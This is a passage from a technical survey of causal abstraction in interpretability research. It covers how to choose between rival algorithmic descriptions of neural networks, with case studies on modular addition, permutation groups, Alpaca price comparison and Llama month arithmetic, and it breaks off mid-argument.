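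The hand-built equality network meets this standard. When both pairs differ, it fails only if one difference is more than 199 times the other, and this limit comes from the weights of 0.99 in its output rule. The description with s and t, the sizes of the two differences, covers these failures without an exception. We can therefore use B1 and B2 for smaller codes and know exactly what we are leaving out.

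Interventions also show that this error occurs after the first layer, when the network compares the two pairs. If we take H1 and H2 from the input 200, 0, 1, 0 and put them into a base whose right pair matches, the network correctly answers 0, so the first layer has registered that the left pair differs. A patch that changed B1 for this input would put the error in the wrong place.

We can't justify idealisation in the same way for layer 7 of Pîslar and colleagues' addition network, where the sum of the first two numbers fitted only some of the inputs. The network solved the task perfectly, so the failed swaps came from errors in the description, not from slips in carrying out that algorithm.

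## Limits on the mapping and success on new inputs

Neither interventional fit nor economy distinguishes between the two rival algorithms that fit the copying layer of the equality network. Researchers have proposed several further conditions that the right description should meet. Most limit the map between the network and the high-level model. Another requires the description to work on inputs that weren't used to find it.

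### Linear read-out

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. It is based on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode concepts as directions in a layer's activation space. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) distinguish a weak and a strong version of this hypothesis in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. The weak version is that networks encode some concepts this way, and the strong version is that such encodings are all we need to explain a network. A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes the strong version, at least for the variables under study.

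The main argument for the restriction is that later layers can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. A unit takes a weighted sum of activations, so it can read such a variable in a single step, as K3 does when it adds H1 and H2. If the variable is encoded in a more complicated way, later layers need several steps to extract it, and it becomes doubtful whether they are reading it or computing it. Geiger, Harding and Icard call linear decodability a decent heuristic for easy read-out, and note that neuroscientists use linear maps between brain recordings and models for similar reasons. Muratore and Mathis add the practical advantage that a linear map lets them compare the size of an edit with the size of the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

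Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax in which researchers used linear maps to look for causal variables. These studies support the hypothesis that networks encode such variables linearly less than they seem to, because a search limited to linear codes can't find any other kind. Requiring the map to be linear also doesn't make a description unique, since both algorithms fit the copying layer without any re-coding.

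### Codes at different scales

Csordás and colleagues found a case where the restriction leads to the wrong conclusion. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a single list of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. The networks had to read up to nine symbols from a set of thirty and then repeat them. All the networks learned the task, and the smallest reached 95% accuracy.

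An obvious high-level model has one variable for the symbol at each position. Csordás and colleagues used a version of distributed alignment search to look for separate directions, first for each position and then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of interventions after which the network produced the whole expected sequence.

| Units in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
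|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled codes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both linear searches failed in the two smallest networks. The researchers then looked at the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In a small network all the gates closed gradually, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

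A decimal number is a one-dimensional code of this kind. We can store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 3.72. The first digit dominates, so we read it off, subtract it, and find the next digit in what remains. To change the second digit from 7 to 5, we add (5 − 7) × 0.1 and get 3.52. We can set each digit separately, but all three are stored along the same line, so no rotation can put them in separate dimensions.

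In the small networks, each symbol has its own direction in the state, and the magnitude along that direction marks the symbol's position. After producing a symbol, the network receives it as its next input and removes it from the state, which exposes the next symbol. Csordás and colleagues call these codes onion representations. To replace a symbol, they subtracted its learned code from the state and added the new symbol's code, both scaled for the position. The last row of the table shows the results. When they fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%.

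The linear search method doesn't seem to have caused the failure, since it succeeded on equally small networks that solve the task without receiving their own outputs as input. A researcher who considered only linear maps would have wrongly concluded that the small networks that do receive their outputs have no variable for the symbol at each position.

It is less clear how much this matters for larger networks. An onion code suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, and the small networks needed one because they had little room to store the sequence. A linear code must distinguish nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position, while an onion code needs only thirty directions. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they point out that language models also have to fit a very large number of features into a comparatively small space. This is a reason to look for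 onion codes in language models, but it is not evidence that they exist there.

Geiger, Harding and Icard, in a text that cites work from 2026, know of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. A candidate from a smaller model, a GPT trained on the game Othello, is disputable. Researchers found a non-linear code for the board, but Neel Nanda and others then found a linear one by describing each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. So whether a code counts as linear can depend on which variable we look for. Sutter and colleagues cite work on language models, including a study by Joshua Engels and others, as evidence for non-linear codes. Geiger, Harding and Icard classify the features in that study as linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional, so a rotation can isolate them if it gives each feature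 more than one dimension.

### Swaps through a dormant unit

A linear map can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap may work through a part of the network that normally does nothing. In their simplest example, a network has one input x and three hidden units. U1 and U3 copy x, and U2 is always 0. The output is 0 × U1 + 2 × U2 + 1 × U3, which equals x. In ordinary runs, the information passes through U3. U1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. U2 is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output, but it stays at 0 in ordinary runs.

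| Run | U1 | U2 | U3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the source's U3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the source's value halfway between U1 and U2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap uses the direction that points equally along U1 and U2. The base and the source differ along this direction only because of U1, which the output ignores. But replacing the base's value along it with the source's adds 2 to both units, and the output responds to U2. The swap passes the test perfectly although U3 never changed. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the swap creates a variable instead of locating one that the network uses.

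They report such a direction in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found such directions in a factual recall task, and they expect them to be common because much of the variation among the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward layers has no effect on anything later. Their account would also explain why researchers can change a fact in a language model by editing weights that don't seem to store it.

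To detect these cases, Makelov and colleagues split the chosen direction into a part that affects the next step and a part that doesn't, then repeat the swap with only the first part. If most of the effect disappears, they regard the result as an illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to U3, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of U3's direction along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so U3 fails the check too.

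The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales it to length one, and that this makes the apparent illusion larger. But in this example, rescaling restores the output to 5. It does the same for the dormant direction, because the two directions have the same readable part. Without rescaling, the dormant direction keeps 40% of its effect and U3 keeps only 20%, so neither version of the check picks out U3.

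Wu and colleagues also object to calling the result an illusion. Since 2 × U2 equals (U1 + U2) − (U1 − U2), we can describe the network as computing x − x + x, with two copies of x that cancel in every ordinary run. The swap changes only one of these copies. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent but find it implausible that so many layers would contain copies that cancel perfectly.

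In the toy network, the wiring supports Makelov and colleagues, since U2 receives nothing from the input. The swap also sets U2 to 2, a value that no input produces. Swapping U3 instead leaves U2 and U3, the two units that feed the output, at values they take together when x is 5. Comparing swapped activations with those from real inputs is therefore a better check here than splitting the direction.

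However, "use only normal pathways" has two weaknesses as a general condition. First, some components of language models are backups that become active only when researchers disable others, but they still belong to the network's mechanism. Second, Makelov and colleagues relied on an earlier analysis of the circuit to know which pathway was normal, so a researcher needs part of the right description before applying the condition.

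The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues note that the directions in those feed-forward layers had an IIA of only 0.0% to 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the ordinary cases right, and they take this to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap shifts GPT-2's preference between the two names, even if the preference doesn't reverse. The low IIA makes this a poor example of a false success, but it doesn't answer the general argument, because a dormant direction can score perfectly in the toy network.

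### Charging for the map

Another proposal is to allow any map but count its complexity, and the algorithm's, against the description. The map in the proof of Sutter and colleagues' theorem would then incur a large penalty. For the equality task with two kinds of object, it needs an entry for each of the 256 combinations of base and source when only B1 is swapped. With ten kinds of object, it needs 100 million entries. The map from H1 and H2 to B1, which sets B1 to 1 if both units are zero, is the same in both cases.

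The circuit M*, which computes the final answer in one step and never compares the right pair separately, is harder to judge because the result depends on which operations we count as elementary. If the only elementary operation is comparing two values, the two descriptions tie at four operations each. M makes three comparisons and the re-coding that turns M* into M adds a fourth, while M* needs one comparison for D1 and three for D2. If we instead count "do the pairs agree?" as a single operation, M* needs only two and is the simpler description of the circuit.

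The onion codes raise the same difficulty. The intervention on them has 34 adjustable numbers per unit, one for each of the thirty symbols and four for the scale. In a network with 1,024 units this makes 34,816, while a rotation of the same state has 523,776. The non-linear map is therefore simpler than the rotation if we count adjustable numbers, but more complex if we count kinds of operation. The count of 34,816 also leaves out the step of identifying the symbol being replaced, which the intervention gets from the input. Reading that symbol from the state instead requires another model, which was right 98% of the time.

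Researchers had already faced this choice with probing classifiers, small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network holds, while a powerful one may learn to compute the property itself from any activations that identify the input. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate, but think none of them settled it. Some researchers controlled for how much a probe can memorise, and others measured accuracy against complexity. A third group used minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to state the labels with the probe's help, so a complex probe scores well only if it saves more bits than its complexity adds.

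Controlling for memorisation is fairly easy in causal abstraction too, and Aryaman Arora and others did it in 2024. For instance, we could subtract the score that the same kind of map achieves on an untrained network. When training and test swaps share names, the reversible networks scored perfectly on trained Pythia models but just as well on untrained ones, so their adjusted score would be zero. This control shows when a map can achieve its score without using anything the network learned. It doesn't determine how much extra complexity a gain of, say, five points in IIA would justify.

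### Assumptions that make a description unique

Researchers who study identifiability ask which assumptions would leave only one answer. As *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains, nobody can recover hidden causal variables exactly without assumptions, so theorems usually guarantee recovery up to harmless differences, such as the order of the variables and a separate re-coding of each. Weaker theorems guarantee recovery only of blocks, which are groups of coordinates that together correspond to a group of hidden variables.

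Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, do without a proposed algorithm. They assume that low-level variables influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. Let A be the table of influences, in which A_ij is 1 if variable i directly affects variable j. Then

A_ij = 1 exactly when Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1 for some factor k,

where Q records which variables feed each factor, and R records which variables each factor feeds. Saulus and colleagues prove that the model made up of the factors is a causal abstraction of the low-level system. To make the factors unique, they add the anchor assumption: each factor has at least one variable that feeds no other factor, and at least one that no other factor feeds. Under this assumption, only one set of factors fits the table, apart from their order.

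The hand-built equality network satisfies the anchor assumption between its hidden layers. H1 and H2 affect K1, K2 and K3, while H3 and H4 affect K1, K2 and K4. The factors are therefore s = H1 + H2 and t = H3 + H4, with K3 and K4 as the anchors on the output side. Since both factors are weighted sums, another of their theorems shows that the values are unique too, up to the choice of zero point and unit. If we removed K3 and K4, which the network doesn't need for its ordinary answers, all four first-layer units would affect the same two units, and a single factor, s − t, would be enough.

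Trained networks are harder to handle because nearly every unit in an ordinary layer affects every unit in the next. The table is then almost all ones, and one factor accounts for the whole pattern. To find several factors, the researcher has to treat weak influences as absent. Saulus and colleagues' method does this by limiting the number of connections, with a tolerance the researcher sets. The researcher also has to choose the number of factors in advance.

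Saulus and colleagues tried the method on five small networks trained to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. One would expect such a network to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One of the three factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects non-linear relations, the scores were 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7. They find the results hard to interpret because a low score may mean that the network uses another strategy. They leave it to future work to test whether changing the factors controls the network.

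*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) points out that each measure of recovery used in such experiments also depends on assumptions about the true factors, the number of dimensions, the sample size and which differences count as harmless. In Saulus and colleagues' simulations with non-linear rules, theory guarantees recovery only up to an arbitrary re-coding of each factor. Ordinary correlation averaged 0.63 in these simulations, while the measure that detects non-linear relations gave 0.70 to 0.79.

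Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study which re-codings preserve a correct description. They assume an exact constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable corresponds to one known block of coordinates. They prove that re-coding values within blocks and then moving coordinates to new positions preserves every abstraction built on those blocks, as long as the researcher tracks where each block goes. Any other invertible re-coding destroys at least one of these abstractions.

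One of their examples replaces the first of two binary variables with a record of whether the two differ, which is essentially the re-coding that connects M and M*. After this change, setting the original first variable to 0 means copying the second variable's current value into the new first variable, rather than setting it to a fixed value. The theorem thus gives a precise reason to treat the re-coding as more than a change of notation. It still allows some mixing between blocks. For example, if a high-level variable records whether X1 and X2 differ, flipping both whenever X3 is 1 leaves that record unchanged.

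The theorem doesn't help to find the blocks or to choose between two ways of dividing a layer. In the copying layer, the original algorithm and the crossed one both meet the theorem's conditions, each with its own blocks.

### Asking authors to state their assumptions

Each of these conditions rests on an assumption about the network, so some researchers want authors to state their assumptions. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers from four areas of the field. None had a section on the assumptions that would make its causal claims identifiable. Instead, the papers commonly offered scores such as faithfulness or the effect of removing a component. Two human coders found the same general pattern in thirty papers, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu ask authors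 to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly recommends matching the strength of a claim to the kind of evidence. Interpretability methods usually provide correlations or the results of interventions, while researchers often want conclusions about what would have happened in a particular case. The paper also warns that interpretable features need not be unique.

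For the copying layer, a researcher who followed this advice would write that if L1 and L2 form one variable, the network compares the first two objects with each other. A reader could then see that another grouping supports the crossed algorithm. Stating the assumption presents the result as a conditional claim that others can check, instead of as a discovery about the network, though it doesn't make either grouping correct.

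### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer not to build a single restriction on maps into the definition of implementation. They expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task, and they think prediction should guide the choice. They think a causal abstraction would be all we could ask for if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one moment. But we nearly always want to know more, such as what the network will do on untried inputs or how further training will change it. The task itself may also have no exact boundary.

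They illustrate this with a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she solves the task by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage pairs of arrows, because she can apply the same comparison to them. If she fails, the state we took to represent sameness represented at most sameness of faces.

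Success on new inputs requires a state that the system itself reaches on those inputs, because a mapping that works as a table of known inputs has no entry for them. Geiger, Harding and Icard also have reason to expect simple algorithms to predict well. There is evidence that networks, like people, tend to learn compact solutions, and that networks begin to generalise as general algorithms replace memorised answers.

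Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used causal variables inside a language model to predict whether it would answer correctly in tasks that involved manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. One method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the key causal variables are present in the model's activations on a given input. The other, value probing, predicts from the values of those variables. Both methods were good at telling right answers from wrong ones on inputs like those used to develop them. On different kinds of input, both did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

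In Geiger, Harding and Icard's example of such a change, a language model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers is given the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Roughly, the model answers correctly when it fits the new input into the algorithm it already uses. Huang and colleagues located the variables with linear maps only, so their results also somewhat support that restriction.

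However, the comparison was between causal features and other features. To learn whether we can use prediction to choose between rival algorithms, we would need to compare the predictions of two causal descriptions that fit the original inputs equally well.

In the equality network, the original algorithm and the crossed one both fit the copying layer perfectly when there are two kinds of object, so no swap among the sixteen possible inputs can distinguish them. Adding a third kind of object, coded 2, creates inputs that can. For the input 0, 0, 1, 2, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the correct answer is 0, which the network gives. The crossed algorithm compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, finds a difference both times, and predicts 1. It is wrong on 24 of the 81 possible inputs, while the original algorithm predicts all 81 correctly.

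### True or only useful

For two kinds of object, the crossed algorithm is still an exact abstraction of the network with the copying layer, so it doesn't follow from the new inputs that the algorithm was false all along. But it covers less than the original, which is a good reason to prefer the original if we care about those inputs.

Sometimes the description that predicts best is one we would not want to call the algorithm. When a network answers every new input correctly, every correct algorithm predicts its answers, including the trivial one that stores only the final result. The network's mistakes help more in choosing between descriptions, but they can lead us to a finer one. The network gets 200, 0, 1, 0 wrong, so someone who wanted only accurate predictions would choose s and t over B1 and B2.

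Repeating the swaps on new inputs is a stricter test than predicting answers, because the intermediate variables must also keep their roles. It rules out maps that work only on inputs they have seen, such as one that matched an untrained Pythia model but failed when Sutter and colleagues changed the names. On the trained model, however, both the reversible network and the linear map worked on new names, so this test gave no reason to prefer the linear map.

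New inputs can therefore refute a general claim about a network, but not a claim restricted to the original inputs. If a researcher says that the network compares the objects in each pair, whatever the objects are, a single unfamiliar object may prove the claim false. A network that can only receive two symbols has no new inputs to test, so both algorithms would remain exact descriptions of its copying layer.

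## Cases where researchers disagreed about a network's algorithm

Researchers have several times published different accounts of the same trained network, or of very similar ones. In each of the four disputes below, all the candidate algorithms solve the task, so researchers needed other evidence to choose between them.

### Clock and pizza

In modular addition, sums start again at zero when they reach some number n, as the hours on a clock do at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and concluded that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

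Take 9 + 5 on a clock with 12 hours, where each hour is 30°. The angles are 270° and 150°, which add up to 420°. This is one full turn and 60°, so the answer is 2. The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so to add two angles x and y it needs two identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150° these give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its point and the point at 60°. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours would score more than 0.998, barely less than the right answer. The network therefore uses several clocks, each with the numbers in a different order, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

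Nanda and colleagues found five such clocks. Their formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they kept only the parts of the scores due to the five clocks, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by 70%.

The identities require the network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer's attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them fixed the attention to give both inputs equal weight. The networks with fixed attention also learned the task, and Zhong and colleagues argued that these networks use a different method, the pizza algorithm, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers.

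For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies at 210°, halfway from the centre to the rim. Doubling 210° gives 420°, so the answer is again 2. All pairs that add to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock. For instance, 4 + 10 is 2 and 5 + 11 is 4, but both midpoints are at the centre. More generally, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(d/2)|, where d is the angle between the two inputs. This factor is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 4 and 10.

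An interchange test on the final answer would have trouble separating the two algorithms. When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the midpoint always determines the sum. Swapping in all of the source's midpoints, or all of its sums, just produces the source's answer, as with D in the equality network. Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores instead. They reduced the inputs of a fixed-attention network to a single circle, and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, against about 75% for the clock formula. Other measurements also distinguished this network from one with ordinary attention:

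| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the right answer's score among inputs equally far apart, relative to all variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to the first and second input | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The clock and pizza algorithms therefore seemed to be competing explanations, each right for its own kind of network. Researchers had told them apart by their scores, which differ even when their answers agree.

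### One algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network that adds modulo 66, one neuron may respond only to numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer in a different way, and the right answer is the one consistent with every group. If a clock's spacing doesn't divide the modulus n, its neurons respond to numbers that lie close together on that clock, which the paper calls an approximate coset.

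McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of clocks proportional to the logarithm of n is enough to give the right answer a clear lead. In trained networks, with and without attention, the number of clocks grew roughly logarithmically. This supports the theory, though the theorem doesn't imply that a network will use so few. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about n/2 clocks, and they don't know why the number falls when they add embeddings or layers. Like D in the equality network, the abstract algorithm is a coarser version of two rivals, so evidence for it doesn't favour either of them.

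Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that networks with ordinary attention also use the pizza algorithm. They study all the neurons that belong to one clock as a group. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to these neurons would lie on a circle, with one point for each sum. If attention had only combined the two points, the inputs would fill a disc, as midpoints do. They found a disc in both a "clock" network and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They then trained hundreds of networks of each kind, and in both kinds the neurons usually responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

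This is good evidence against the clock at one stage, the input to the neurons. But it comes from the shapes of activations, not from the effects of changing them, and the two kinds of network may still differ at later stages. In a pure pizza network, the factor |cos(d/2)| would keep the clock formula from explaining more than about 81% of the variation in what the output layer reads from the neurons. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98% in their network, so its neurons apparently correct for much of the pizza algorithm's dependence on that factor.

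The original account still holds when the network is described in less detail, because it attributed the addition of angles to attention and neurons together. The clock and pizza accounts differ only on what attention passes to the neurons, so much of the dispute disappeared when researchers described the network that way.

The choice of coding mattered even more for modular multiplication. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every clock, which suggested a messier algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this impression came from analysing the numbers in the order that suits addition. Every non-zero remainder modulo a prime is a power of a single number, so we can multiply remainders by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network uses few clocks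 and its neurons fall into clear groups. The mathematics of the task determines this re-coding in advance, so it can't be fitted to the network as a trained map can.

### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects (called S₅). Researchers train a small network to take two permutations and output their combination. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that such a network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the product back into a permutation. The trigonometric method for modular addition is a special case, since a rotation can be written as a matrix.

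Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and proposed a different algorithm, in which each neuron sorts permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that send object 2 to place 4". If the second permutation acts first, the combination sends object 2 to place 4 only if the second permutation moves object 2 to the place whose contents the first permutation then moves to place 4. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one from each input, that cancel when the two places match. If they don't cancel, the neuron can fire and raise the scores of the permutations that don't send object 2 to place 4.

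Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were correct but incomplete. All the networks they examined had both properties. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues' account fit many choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers.

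The more complete account uses a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In the main example for S₅, there are five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of them, 25 in all. If x and y are the inputs, the score of a possible answer z is

score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × max(0, a · (b − b′)),

where ρ turns a permutation into its matrix, a is a fixed vector, and the sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′. If z is right, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place, and the first factor is just b · b′. This is positive only when b and b′ are the same, and then the second factor is zero. The right answer therefore incurs no penalty. For a wrong answer, the matrix can turn b′ into a different vector b for which the second factor is positive, and this lowers the score.

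Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one input has the form this account requires exactly when it has both of the earlier properties. Their account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix for S₅ much more often than another. The more common kind needs at least 25 neurons, and the other needs at least 100.

### Judging an explanation by what it helps to prove

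To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method that Jason Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024. It is based on the idea that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Researchers use the explanation to build an idealised network and calculate how far the right answer's score exceeds the next highest. They then calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. On any input where the lead is greater than that limit, the real network must be right. The guarantee is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation usually gives a very weak guarantee.

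Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy. Computing a guarantee from the new explanation took 0.75 seconds, and the guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Many of the networks with a guarantee of zero departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The guarantee from the coset account was 0% for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

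Completeness settled this disagreement after interventions had failed to. The interventions of Stander and colleagues had agreed with the coset account, but so did the results when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account can't be right. Proofs, on the other hand, can fail to support a correct explanation. A high guaranteed accuracy is strong support for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero may only mean that someone turned the explanation into a proof clumsily, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The method also penalizes complexity, because an explanation that amounts to a lookup table would save no time over checking every input.

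In 2025, McCracken and colleagues conjectured that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. They say the coset results refute the claim that the matrix account is universal. This seems too strong, since Wu and colleagues found both properties in the same neurons. The evidence for the conjecture comes only from modular addition and permutation groups, which McCracken and colleagues regard as opposite extremes.

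### Comparing prices in Alpaca

Interchange interventions distinguished between rival algorithms in Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked the model to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They proposed four algorithms for the task and looked for each one's intermediate variables with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions a variable needs.

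| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The test supports the first two algorithms, which are nested like the equality algorithms with B1 alone and with both B1 and B2. The other two are rivals to these, and their scores are less than halfway from the random baseline to Alpaca's own accuracy.

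Wu and colleagues also checked whether the variables kept their roles on new inputs. They found directions for the first algorithm with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then tested the same directions with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The IIA was 0.94 with the original limits and 0.95 with the new ones. An untrained network of the same design reached an IIA of up to 0.69, barely more than the 0.66 it could get by always giving the most common answer. Its score fell to zero in all of these checks.

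Wu and colleagues' result for the inputs Alpaca gets wrong is harder to interpret. The second algorithm still had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.71 on them. Wu and colleagues compare this with Alpaca's accuracy of zero on these inputs and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the answer. But even swaps at an irrelevant site would score above zero. The task has only two possible answers, so when a swap should reverse the correct answer, Alpaca's unchanged wrong answer counts as a success.

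Wu and colleagues also searched only seven layers, from the first digit of the price onwards, and allowed only rotations. The limits appear earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca might store the interval there and use it when it makes the two comparisons. Sutter and colleagues later found that flexible maps made rival algorithms score alike, which suggests that the gap in the table may depend on the restriction to rotations. Interchange interventions, with support from new inputs, therefore decided this case only for the locations searched and only for rotations.

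### Months in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* compares two ways Llama-3.1-8B could answer "what month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might start at August and move six places around it. Alternatively, since August is the eighth month, the model could add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 into February.

Swaps between questions about months can't easily separate the two algorithms, because a stored 14 and a stored 2 both lead to February. Swaps of the resulting month after the neurons in layer 18 succeeded almost every time, as both algorithms predict. The researchers therefore moved activations between different tasks. When they put activations from the question about August into a prompt such as "a + b =", the model tended to answer 14, which the clock algorithm gave no reason to expect. Questions whose sums are 3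 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March. Overall, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month.

Swaps in the other direction also worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For example, activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer February. The clock algorithm needs a circle where the model combines the month and the number, which happens at the last word of the prompt in layer 18. The researchers also couldn't reliably find a circle at that word until layers 22 to 25.

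Llama's mistakes support the same conclusion. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct sum is 10 + 20 = 30. When the researchers moved activations from wrongly answered questions like this one into addition prompts, the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases. Many errors therefore arise when the model converts the sum into a month, a step the clock algorithm doesn't have.

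It is still true, as a coarse description, that Llama combines a month and a number into another month, and the claim that it does so by ordinary addition is a more detailed version of that description. The claim that Llama uses a 12-month clock is a rival to the addition account. A new intervention ruled out the clock by including an effect that depends on the difference between 14 and 2, which are the same position on a 12-month clock.

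The finer description of the addition still includes modular arithmetic, but with moduli that suit decimal numbers instead of months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 whose removal reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Groups of these neurons compute the sum modulo 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the sum is 14, the group for 5 should indicate a remainder of 4, and the group for 2 should indicate an even number. The paper covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and it does not establish how Llama gets from 14 to February.

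## Whether there must be one right description

In the disputes over modular addition, permutations, prices and months, more evidence either favoured one algorithm or showed that the candidates were parts of a broader account. Future disputes may not be resolved this way. If two algorithms fit the results of every test equally well, there may be no fact about which one the network runs.

### The argument against a single answer

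The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

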